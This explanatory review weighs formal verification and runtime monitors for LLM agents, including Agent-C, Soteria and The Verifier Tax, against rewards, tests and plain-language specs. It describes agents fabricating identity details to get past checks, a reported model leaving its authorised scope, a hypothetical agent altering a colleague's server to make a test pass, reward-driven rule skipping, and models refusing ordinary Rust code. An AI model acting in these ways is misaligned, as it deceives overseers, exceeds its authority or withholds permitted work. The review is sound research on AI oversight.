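Here ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". For every call t that looks up an order, there must be an earlier call s that identified a customer, and the account that s found must own the order in t.

Suppose a customer asks about an order and the model first proposes a call to look it up. Agent-C reads the order's owner from the shop's database, adds the proposed call to the record of earlier calls, and passes the record and the rules to a solver. The solver checks whether any continuation of the run could satisfy every rule. None can, because the rules require a step before the lookup that the agent hasn't taken, and taking it afterward would not satisfy them. Agent-C therefore discards the call before the tool runs.

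The model then tries again. With an open-weight model, Agent-C has access to the probability of each possible next piece of text, so it returns to the start of the call and makes the rejected choice less likely. The companies behind GPT-5 and Claude don't expose all these probabilities, so with those models Agent-C requests a whole new call. Agent-C doesn't work out the right call itself, but accepts the next one the model proposes that passes the check, such as a search for the customer's email address. If the model runs out of attempts, Agent-C carries out none of the rejected calls and records an error for the model to read.

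A rule that requires a later action, such as paying every approved refund, needs a second check because the action might still happen before the session ends. When the model tries to end the session, Agent-C adds an end marker to the record and runs the solver again. If a payment is missing, the session ends in an error. The paper's proof of compliance covers only sessions that end normally, so Agent-C doesn't guarantee that every approved refund is paid.

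### What Agent-C's tests found

Kamath and colleagues used τ-bench, a benchmark in which one language model plays a customer and another, bound by a written policy, handles the request with a company's tools. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. They added 34 tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as details of another person's order.

Across all these tasks, conformance (the share of runs that broke no rule) rose from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5 and from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table covers only the ordinary tasks, and each cell gives the result without Agent-C, then with it.

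| Model and tasks | Runs that broke no rule | Tasks completed without breaking a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |

The conformance result is roughly what the proof predicts, so it mainly confirms that the software works. The second column is more informative, because a program that blocked everything would also achieve perfect conformance. Enforcement didn't stop these models from finishing their work. The gains are small, though, at fewer than five tasks in every row. Some may also come from tasks that the unrestricted agent finished by breaking a rule, since the measure gives no credit for those. (The paper's abstract reports higher completion rates than its detailed results imply.)

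Weaker models gained more. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B completed 25.5% of retail tasks within the rules on its own and 53.3% with Agent-C. On ordinary tasks, Agent-C averaged 480 seconds with this model, compared with 333 for the unrestricted agent.

One of the paper's rules shows how a formula can fall short of the policy it translates. The policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The formula checks for the second option by testing whether the payment method's identifier contains "gift_card". On its own, it would accept a gift card belonging to somebody else, although Kamath and colleagues call it a faithful translation. Unless the refund tool or another rule rejects such a refund, Agent-C will allow it and record perfect conformance.

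They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the retail rules from the policy. An agent using the smaller Qwen3-8B model completed 42.1% of retail tasks under these rules, the same as under the hand-written ones. This result is more encouraging than most of the research on translating English into logic, although the test covered only one policy and one agent.

### Many interceptions, few safe completions

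*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) used the same benchmark and reached a much more pessimistic result. It tested two small open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Zhipu's GLM-4-9B, in three designs. In the simplest, the model called tools directly. In the other two, the same model also acted as a planner and as a verifier that could reject proposed actions, and in one of these the verifier's prompt included safety rules from the company's policy. The verifier was a prompted language model, so the study tested enforcement but not formal enforcement.

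Sah and colleagues report that the verifiers intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but that in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely. Each cell in the table gives the result for direct tool calls first, then for the verifier with safety rules.

| Model and tasks | Tasks completed | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
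| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% |

The agents completed almost nothing safely with or without a verifier, and adding one changed overall completion little, so these results don't show that blocking unsafe actions leaves agents unable to finish. The clearest drawback was extra computation, as the designs with a verifier processed between 2.0 and 2.8 times as much text.

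Most of the violations involved identity data. In 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs, an audit program found that the agent had used details with no basis in the records it had retrieved, often to get past an identity check. But the verifier's instructions were to approve every call that searches for a customer's identity, so a verifier that followed them would have let false details through at the step where they mattered most. The 94% evidently excludes much of what the audit counted as a violation.

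The audit may also have been too strict. Its definition covers identifiers "not grounded in retrieved environment state". Read literally, this includes an order number the customer typed. If the program applied the definition that way, some of the runs labeled unsafe were ordinary customer service.

Rejections sometimes worked as intended. In one airline task, a customer asked for a full refund and claimed to have booked ten hours earlier. The agent planned to pay, but the verifier rejected the refund because the booking was more than 24 hours old and had no insurance. The agent then explained the policy and, when the customer insisted, passed the request to a human. Recoveries like this were uncommon. About 21% of GPT-OSS-20B's airline runs with a blocked action still succeeded. The paper reports a recovery rate of zero after safety rejections in retail, but this is based on only three cases.

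### Why the two studies disagree

The strength of the models explains part of the difference. Sonnet 4.5 completed 76.5% of retail tasks within the rules without enforcement, so it usually had a compliant way forward when Agent-C rejected a call. But small models also did fairly well with Agent-C. Qwen3-8B, which has fewer parameters than either model in the other study, completed 42.1% of retail tasks within the rules, up from 11.3% without Agent-C.

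The simulated customers also differed, with Kamath and colleagues using Sonnet 4.5 and Sah and colleagues using a model with seven billion parameters. An agent can't verify the identity of a customer who forgets their email address or won't answer questions.

The systems also differ in how they handle repeated rejections. Both let the model try again, but Agent-C never carries out a call that fails the solver's check. In Sah and colleagues' designs, the third rejected proposal in a row went ahead by default, to keep the conversation moving. This happened in fewer than 1.5% of the runs with a verifier, so it explains little of the gap, but a shop would not want a payment system that allows rejected actions after repeated attempts.

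Agent-C's method of replacing rejected calls had a modest effect of its own on task completion. Qwen3-8B completed 42.1% of retail tasks with this method, but 36.5% when Kamath and colleagues made it rewrite each rejected call from scratch, as closed models must. Conformance was 100% in both cases.

The most important difference between the two studies is probably what they count as safe. Agent-C's lookup rule requires that an email search found the account that owns the order, but it doesn't restrict where the email address came from. If the model supplied the right address without the customer having given it, the run would satisfy this rule but count as a violation in Sah and colleagues' audit. To catch such runs, Sah and colleagues propose a mechanical check that every identifier appeared in an earlier tool result. A practical version would also have to accept details that the customer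 typed.

### Verifying the plan before acting

Checking calls one at a time can also leave an agent unable to finish a task it has started. Suppose an airline customer wants to change flights. The agent cancels the old booking, and the monitor then blocks the new one because the airline doesn't accept the customer's only means of payment. Every call that ran obeyed the rules, but the customer has no flight. Requiring a new booking after each cancellation wouldn't prevent this in Agent-C, because its solver would allow the cancellation as long as some compliant booking was logically possible. Agent-C has no world model to predict whether the booking will succeed.

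*Soteria* addresses this by having the model write a plan first. The plan is a flowchart in which each step calls a tool and may branch on the result. A verifier checks that every path through it gives the tools valid inputs, cannot get stuck, and complies with the policy. In the paper's example, a plan for cancelling a reservation checks that the customer booked within the last 24 hours but not whether they have already flown. The verifier rejects the plan before the agent acts.

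The model gets several attempts to repair a rejected plan. If no version passes completely, the agent follows the best one while a monitor checks each call against the rules. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent can consult the flowchart for another route.

The tests covered 207 tasks and four models, including Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model. Of these tasks, 43 involved files, documents and command lines and came from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks. The rest came from a newer version of the airline and retail benchmark. Conformance was 100% throughout. The table gives the results for Opus 4.6.

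| Tasks | Completed, no enforcement | Completed without a violation, no enforcement | Completed without a violation, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

On the airline and retail tasks, the agent with Soteria completed far more work and broke no rules. This is strong evidence that enforcement need not make an agent less useful. On Toolathlon, however, there was a trade-off. Without enforcement, Opus 4.6 completed 13 of the 43 tasks, five of them without a violation. With Soteria, it completed eight, all without a violation. One Toolathlon rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, but an agent that skips this step may still have written the file correctly. A user who cares only about the finished work would have had five fewer completed tasks with Soteria.

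Formal checking accounts for only part of the gains. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4 mini completed 34% without a violation with neither a plan nor a guardrail. An unverified plan raised this to 44%, and verifying the plan raised it to 46%. Adding a library of ready-made procedures brought it to 50%, and adding the runtime monitor brought it to 60%. With verified plans but no monitor, conformance was only 80%, partly because the model could depart from its plan.

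Soteria's rules took people a few hours to prepare for each benchmark. A language model drafted them from the policy, and the researchers checked the drafts clause by clause, ending with 24 formulas for the airline, 33 for the shop and 41 for Toolathlon. While auditing the results, they corrected wrongly written rules and added missing ones. The final rules therefore fit the test tasks better than the first version did, and new tasks might expose further omissions. A company can spend a few hours on a policy it will apply to thousands of requests, but the user of a general-purpose agent is unlikely to spend that long on a one-off task.

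### Conformance and harm

Kamath and colleagues also report that Agent-C reduced harm to 0%. They count a run as harmful only if the agent both breaks a rule and completes the forbidden task, so perfect conformance guarantees a harm score of zero. If a rule is missing or allows the wrong gift card, an agent can cause a loss that this measure does not count.

Breaking a rule also doesn't always cause harm. In the 17 retail tasks with a malicious customer, the unrestricted Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in 13 but completed the forbidden task in only five. An agent that skips an identity check may also be serving the real customer, in which case the database ends up in the right state and nobody loses anything. Identity rules are still worth enforcing because the same behaviour would have let an impostor in, but the number of violations doesn't measure how much damage enforcement prevented.

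On Toolathlon, Opus 4.6 with Soteria followed every rule in all 43 tasks but failed 35 of the tasks, so conformance can be a poor guide to the quality of the work. The 100% conformance rate also doesn't distinguish harmless failures from harmful ones. In some tasks the agent may have stopped early and changed nothing, while in others it may have left behind a document with wrong figures.

These systems reduce the first probability in the inequality, that the reported trace violates the formula, almost to zero. None of the tests measures the other two probabilities. The benchmarks do compare the final state of the database with the intended one, which exposes some failures that the rules allow, but only for tasks whose right answer someone has already worked out.

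### How strong the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues tried to assess this whole literature systematically. They searched six databases in May 2026, screened 71 papers and kept 38. One reviewer did the original screening. Three authors later independently screened the results of a repeated search and agreed well (a score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect).

Six of the 38 studies were rated at low risk of bias, 14 at moderate risk and 12 at high risk. The other six were surveys, position papers or system descriptions that made no testable claim about verification. Nine main claims were assessed with GRADE, a system for rating how far a body of evidence can be trusted. Seven received the lowest rating, "very low", which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. Each of the seven rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

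They conclude that runtime monitoring is the most mature approach to enforcement, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a plan. Long plans are hard to verify partly because each choice multiplies the number of possible paths. A plan with 30 independent yes-or-no choices has more than a billion. A verifier can group paths that reach the same step, as Soteria's does. But Soteria also rejects any plan that loops back to an earlier step, which an agent working for days on an open-ended project would often need to do.

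The review also concludes that no system yet gives a formally grounded safety guarantee for a whole task. Soteria comes closest among the systems described here, in domains where people have already checked the rules and described the tools. None of these systems takes an open-ended user request, writes a complete specification for it and enforces that specification. Dantas and colleagues say the most important open problems include translating requirements into formulas that keep their meaning and enforcing safety over whole plans.

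Dantas and colleagues repeat the finding that blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks completed safely in most settings. They acknowledge that the figures come from Sah and colleagues, so the review doesn't confirm them independently. Their explanation that agents found other unsafe routes needs correcting, because it overlooks how rarely the same agents completed a task safely when nothing was blocking them.

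### Leaving the authorised scope

Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). This could have been a failure of compliance or of specification, depending on how OpenAI had defined the scope.

If the testers listed the systems the model could use and it used others, it broke a clear rule. Enforcement is designed for this kind of failure, but it works only if every route to the other systems passes through the monitor.

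But people often leave the scope of a task unstated. If a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test, and the agent changes the settings on a colleague's server to make it pass, the programmer will say it exceeded its authority. A monitor would have had no rule to enforce unless somebody had written one about the server. The reported description of GPT-6.1 Astra fits either case.

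## Is a formula safer than a reward, a test or plain instructions?

A shop that doesn't give its refund agent a formula has to state what it wants in some other way. It can award the agent points, train a second model to judge the agent's work, write tests, or explain its policy in English. Any of these can differ from what the shop intended. A formula reduces specification risk only if it differs less from that intent, or if people notice the difference sooner.

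| Objective stated as | How errors arise | Who can notice them | What guides the agent in an unforeseen case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | A missing clause, a wrong operator or a wrong label | People who read logic, or anyone shown a bad run that it accepts | Nothing beyond the existing clauses |
| Numerical reward | An outcome has the wrong value, or none | Mostly people who watch the trained agent | Whatever scores highest |
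| Learned reward model | Human judges make mistakes, or the model generalises badly from their judgements | People who compare its scores with their own opinions | A guess based on similar cases |
| Tests | A situation is missing, or the expected answer is wrong | Anyone who knows the right answer | Nothing, unless a test happens to cover it |
| Plain language | Vague words or conflicting rules | Most people who can read the language | The agent's own reading of the text and context |

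### What a reward can't express

Agents that learn by trial and error usually receive a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the agent's action and the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that some simple tasks cannot be expressed with such a reward. In one example, a robot moves on a grid, and the state is the square it is on. The robot may choose any of the four directions but must then always move in that direction.

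Suppose the robot can start on any square, and that always moving left and always moving right are both acceptable. The reward must then make both policies optimal, so moving left must be exactly as good as moving right on every square. But then a policy of moving left on some squares and right on others is also optimal, even though the robot keeps turning round. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general rule that any policy mixing the actions of two optimal policies must itself be optimal.

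A formula can express the task directly:

G left ∨ G right ∨ G up ∨ G down

Here ∨ means "or", and each proposition is true when the robot moves in the direction it names. The formula applies to the whole trace, so it rejects any run in which the robot turns. A reward machine can also express the task by changing state on the first move to record the direction, then penalising any move in a different direction.

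The Markov reward lacks memory, so a designer can also repair it by adding the first direction to the state. The same is true of the refund agent. If the state is only the customer's latest message, no Markov reward can distinguish a payment made after the identity check from one made before it, but the reward can penalise early payments once the state also records whether the customer has been through the check. The designer has to know which facts to record, but writing a formula requires the same knowledge. The practical advantage of formulas is therefore smaller than the theorem may suggest.

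Another theorem by Abel and colleagues matters more for general-purpose agents. A task can have a suitable Markov reward in each of several environments even if no single reward works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know where the agent will work may therefore be unable to write a suitable reward, whereas an LTL formula keeps its meaning wherever its propositions make sense.

Rewards are better at expressing trade-offs, such as how many minutes of waiting are as bad as one error. But the designer then has to assign a value to every outcome, and Abel and colleagues cite the difficulty of deciding how much to penalize a scuffed wall or a dropped fork. The agent may sacrifice any outcome that has no assigned value, as the content-recommendation agent did with diversity.

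A reward can also make a forbidden action worthwhile. Suppose the shop awards ten points for each closed request and deducts five for each refund to an unverified customer. An agent that skips the identity check and issues the refund still gains five points, so it will skip the check whenever the check would stop it from closing the request. The shop's manager could read both numbers and not notice this. The formula ¬refund W verified forbids the refund regardless of how many points the agent would gain.

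### Learned judges and tests

A reward model is a neural network that learns from people's judgements, typically about which of two answers is better, and then scores the agent's work. People don't have to list everything that matters, since the model might penalise a double payment because its human judges disliked similar mistakes. But they can't tell by inspecting the network how it will score a new case, and an agent that maximises the score will tend to find cases where the model scores work too highly.

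The judgements themselves can be hard to interpret. Abel and colleagues cite research in which people's feedback depended on the agent's whole policy, not just on its latest action. For example, a trainer might praise a beginner for a step but not praise an expert for the same step. A model that treats the praise as a rating of the step alone will learn the wrong value for it.

Tests can catch mistakes that formulas often miss, because a test fixes the result for one case, whereas a formula usually constrains every case but only in part. Suppose the shop tests the agent on a $30 order and requires that the customer's card receive exactly $30 and that no other balance change except the shop's. An agent that pays twice or pays a stranger will fail this test, even if the person who wrote it never thought of either mistake, but will satisfy the refund formula. Lahiri counts tests as formal specifications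 too, and places them at the low-effort end of a range that also includes assertions inside a program, logical contracts and special-purpose languages from which a machine can generate correct code.

However, the test covers only that order. An agent that pays twice only when the first payment times out will pass unless a test includes a timeout. Lahiri therefore recommends using tests to check whether a formula is right, and the formula to cover inputs that no test includes.

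### Stress-testing plain language

Developers of general-purpose assistants state many of their objectives in documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, and use these documents in training. Most people can understand a rule like "assume best intentions", but they can't tell from that rule alone where it conflicts with another.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for such conflicts on a large scale. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Language models then wrote requests that force a choice between the two values in a pair. In one, a user about to address the board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will save 50% on IT costs. Twelve models from four companies answered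 the requests, and a language model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. The answers diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of a varied set of about 300,000 requests.

Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the only detailed public document of this kind they found. Three language models, each given the whole document, judged the answers. An answer failed if a majority called it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each column below covers 1,000 scenarios.

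| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random scenarios | Scenarios where these models disagreed strongly |
|---|---|---|
| All complied | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| At least one failed | 23.9% | 82.1% |
| All failed | 1.1% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues take the rise in the last row as a sign of faults in the document, because if five different answers all fail, perhaps no answer could have complied. They found, for example, that when a request could serve either research or harm, answering it can break a safety rule, while refusing can break the rule about assuming best intentions. In another scenario, all five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the document asks them to present views from across the spectrum of opinion.

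These examples are stronger evidence of contradictions than the percentages are. Failures of every kind were more common where the models disagreed. Among scenarios with at least one failure, all five models failed in about 4.6% of the random ones and 6.2% of those where the models disagreed, a much smaller difference. Models from one company may also share a flaw from training rather than from the document. Since the scenarios set values against each other on purpose, 1.1% does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

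The judges often disagreed too. Each pair gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of 5,000 answers, and overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied it. One judge passed the answer because it contained no falsehoods, and another failed it because it omitted well-established theories.

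A formula would avoid this kind of disagreement unless it relied on a language model to label a proposition such as *factually-accurate* as true or false.

### When the instructions run out

One of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios also shows the main advantage of plain language. A user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence. All the OpenAI models declined to explain how to make a gun, and the judges passed every answer. Some of the models also suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves, though the document apparently didn't require this.

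A capable model has learned a lot about what people usually want, so it may recognise a double payment as a mistake even if the shop's policy doesn't mention one. Developers can ask for this kind of judgement in a plain-language document, as OpenAI does in a section telling models to respect both the letter and the spirit of their instructions. A verifier can only apply the rules as written.

When a policy doesn't cover a request, the model may fall back on its own priorities. In the stress test, Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, while OpenAI's models put more weight on efficiency. Two agents with the same policy could therefore handle the same unforeseen request differently, and the policy's author might disagree with both.

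Context can also mislead a model. Some larger models refused to write ordinary code in the programming language Rust, apparently because the code used a standard feature called "unsafe", while smaller versions treated the request as harmless. This is a single example from 2025 or earlier, but it is a reason not to assume that a more capable model always interprets instructions more sensibly.

A solver can often prove that no run satisfies two formulas at once, so the author can resolve the conflict before the agent starts work. In a plain-language policy, a conflict may stay hidden until a customer's request exposes it. The agent can then try to find a sensible compromise, whereas strict enforcement of conflicting formulas would block every option. A shop would probably prefer the block when the agent is about to send money and the compromise when it is drafting an apology.

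Developers can also mix the two. Zhang and colleagues describe Rule Based Rewards, a training method that breaks a written specification into yes-or-no propositions, such as "contains profanity", and combines them into a reward. This makes the objective easier to inspect than a single learned score.

### Agents with and without a formal step

The best way to settle the question would be to give the same task to two agents that differ only in whether they use a formula. *VernaCopter* (van de Laar, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) came fairly close, using a simulated drone. In the system it describes, GPT-4o translates an English command into signal temporal logic, and an optimiser calculates a path that satisfies the formula. In the comparison version, GPT-4o writes the path itself.

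One task was to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. The other was to fetch a key that opens a door, then reach a treasure chest without touching the walls.

| Task and measure | With a formula | Without a formula |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles: reached the goal | 50 of 50 | 23 of 45 |
| Obstacles: no collision | 50 of 50 | 16 of 45 |
| Treasure: reached the goal | 50 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Treasure: no collision | 50 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

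These differences are large, but the system with the formula also had the optimiser. Language models of that time were poor at geometry, and the optimiser did that work for GPT-4o. A fairer test would have included a version with an optimiser but no logical formula, for example one where GPT-4o listed points for the drone to visit.

The translation was also easy. GPT-4o's instructions included a worked example almost the same as the first task, in which the drone had to reach a goal and avoid an obstacle. All 50 trials of a task used the same command in the same room, so they measure consistency more than the ability to handle new requests. The paper warns that the system can write a formula so strict that the optimiser finds no path, even when a good one exists.

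Later comparisons have similar limits. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) compares a small model that writes a planning problem for a conventional planner with commercial models that plan directly. The paper notes that the comparison is not like-for-like, because only the small model gets help from a planner. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tested language models both as direct planners and as writers of formal problems, using four reasoning models, four formal languages and four sets of problems. Adding one sentence containing an extra constraint consistently halved performance. Using a formal language therefore doesn't make a model reliable when users add the kind of conditions that real requests contain.

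The Agent-C tests gave a cleaner comparison because they ran the same models with and without enforcement, but they measured safety by the same rules that Agent-C enforced.

None of these comparisons measures harm independently of the formula or the stated task. If a user forgets to mention that the drone shouldn't fly over people, a path above a crowd counts as a success for both systems. An independent test would have people judge complete runs without seeing the formula or knowing which agent produced them. It would need roughly 900 runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5% to 2.5% in the share of runs they reject, at the usual 5% significance level.

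### Does a proof make people check less?

Even if a formula makes an agent safer, people may respond by checking its work less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every 1,000 tasks go wrong and reviewers catch 60 of them, leaving 40. If a proof prevents half of the failures, but reviewers relax and catch only 10 of the remaining 50, 40 failures still get through and the proof has brought no benefit.

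For this to happen, the proof has to make people trust the agent more and then check it less. The evidence for greater trust is mixed. *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?* (2025) reports that participants were more willing to use a password manager with formally verified parts. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025), 520 people imagined investing an inheritance through an online adviser. Each read that the adviser was an AI formally proven to take their preferences into account, a certified AI, an AI without any assurance, or a human. The type of assurance had almost no effect on trust. The median investment was higher with the verified adviser, at €65,000 compared with €50,000, but this difference was only descriptive. Learning whether an investment had succeeded mattered much more.

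Neither study measured whether people checked less. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written course materials that an expert had checked, explains how this might happen. Students can use a "verified" label as a substitute for checking the material themselves, and the label may stay in place after the expert's checks have become cursory. The study argues that this risk exists but doesn't measure it, and the label referred to a person's review, not a proof.

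There is better evidence about AI reviewers, and people increasingly have language models check code. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) gave language models code functions with a security flaw, corrected versions of the same functions, and notes from a code-analysis program, some of which were false. False assurances that a safety check was present made some models much worse at finding the flaw, with detection up to 19 percentage points lower than with true notes about the same operations. False alarms about a missing check never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. In a replication with seven models, false assurances shifted verdicts more than false alarms did.

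A valid proof is true, unlike the fabricated notes in this experiment, but a reviewer who thinks it covers more than it does is similarly misled and has just as little reason to check. Telling the models to be sceptical didn't reliably help. Having one model check each note in a separate step recovered 12 points of accuracy, but a second model gained only half as much, and its gain was not statistically significant.

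Real software also gives grounds for the worry. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), an audit of two cryptographic libraries whose developers use formal verification, describes 13 vulnerabilities. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in part of the messaging app Signal. Four were in verified specification or proof code, such as a wrong constant in the description of an encryption method. Kobeissi blames the way developers communicate the boundary between what they have proved and what they merely trust. The audit doesn't show whether anyone would have found these faults sooner without the proofs.

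### Assumptions that people can challenge

The best reply to the worry about false assurance is that people can write down the assumptions behind a proof, which makes them easier to challenge. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, makes a similar argument on behalf of Cryspen, the company behind one of the libraries in Kobeissi's audit. He writes that proofs let reviewers concentrate on whatever remains unverified. His example is HACL*, an older cryptographic library with 245,000 lines of verified source code and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. In nine years, its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications, while users more often found bugs in the unverified code.

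Such a map helps only if it is accurate, and by February 2026 Cryspen had begun to rewrite its documentation to state its guarantees more precisely. That month, Bhargavan wrote that nobody had found a bug in the verified code of the newer library, libcrux. The latest version of Kobeissi's paper, from June, reports the four faults in verified specification and proof code. Kobeissi could identify these as failures of verification because the developers had published what they claimed to have proved. Nobody could audit a learned reward model in this way, because it has no list of claims to check it against.

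Checking a specification also has to be easy enough that people will do it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises five experiments by Vasconcelos and others, in which people engaged more with an AI's answer when checking it took less effort or the stakes were higher. A page of temporal logic takes most people a lot of effort to check, and participants in the capture-the-flag experiments were almost as confident in their wrong readings as in their right ones.

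One way to reduce this burden is to show people how the formal system interpreted what they wrote. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates students' mathematical proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and displays its interpretation of every step in ordinary language beside the verdict. Guo and colleagues argue that users can trust the verdict only after confirming that the tool checked the reasoning they intended.

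The refund shop could do the same with its propositions. Few people would question a certificate stating that the agent pays only verified customers. If the shop instead wrote that the agent pays only people who have entered a code sent to the customer's phone, any clerk could ask what happens when the phone is stolen.
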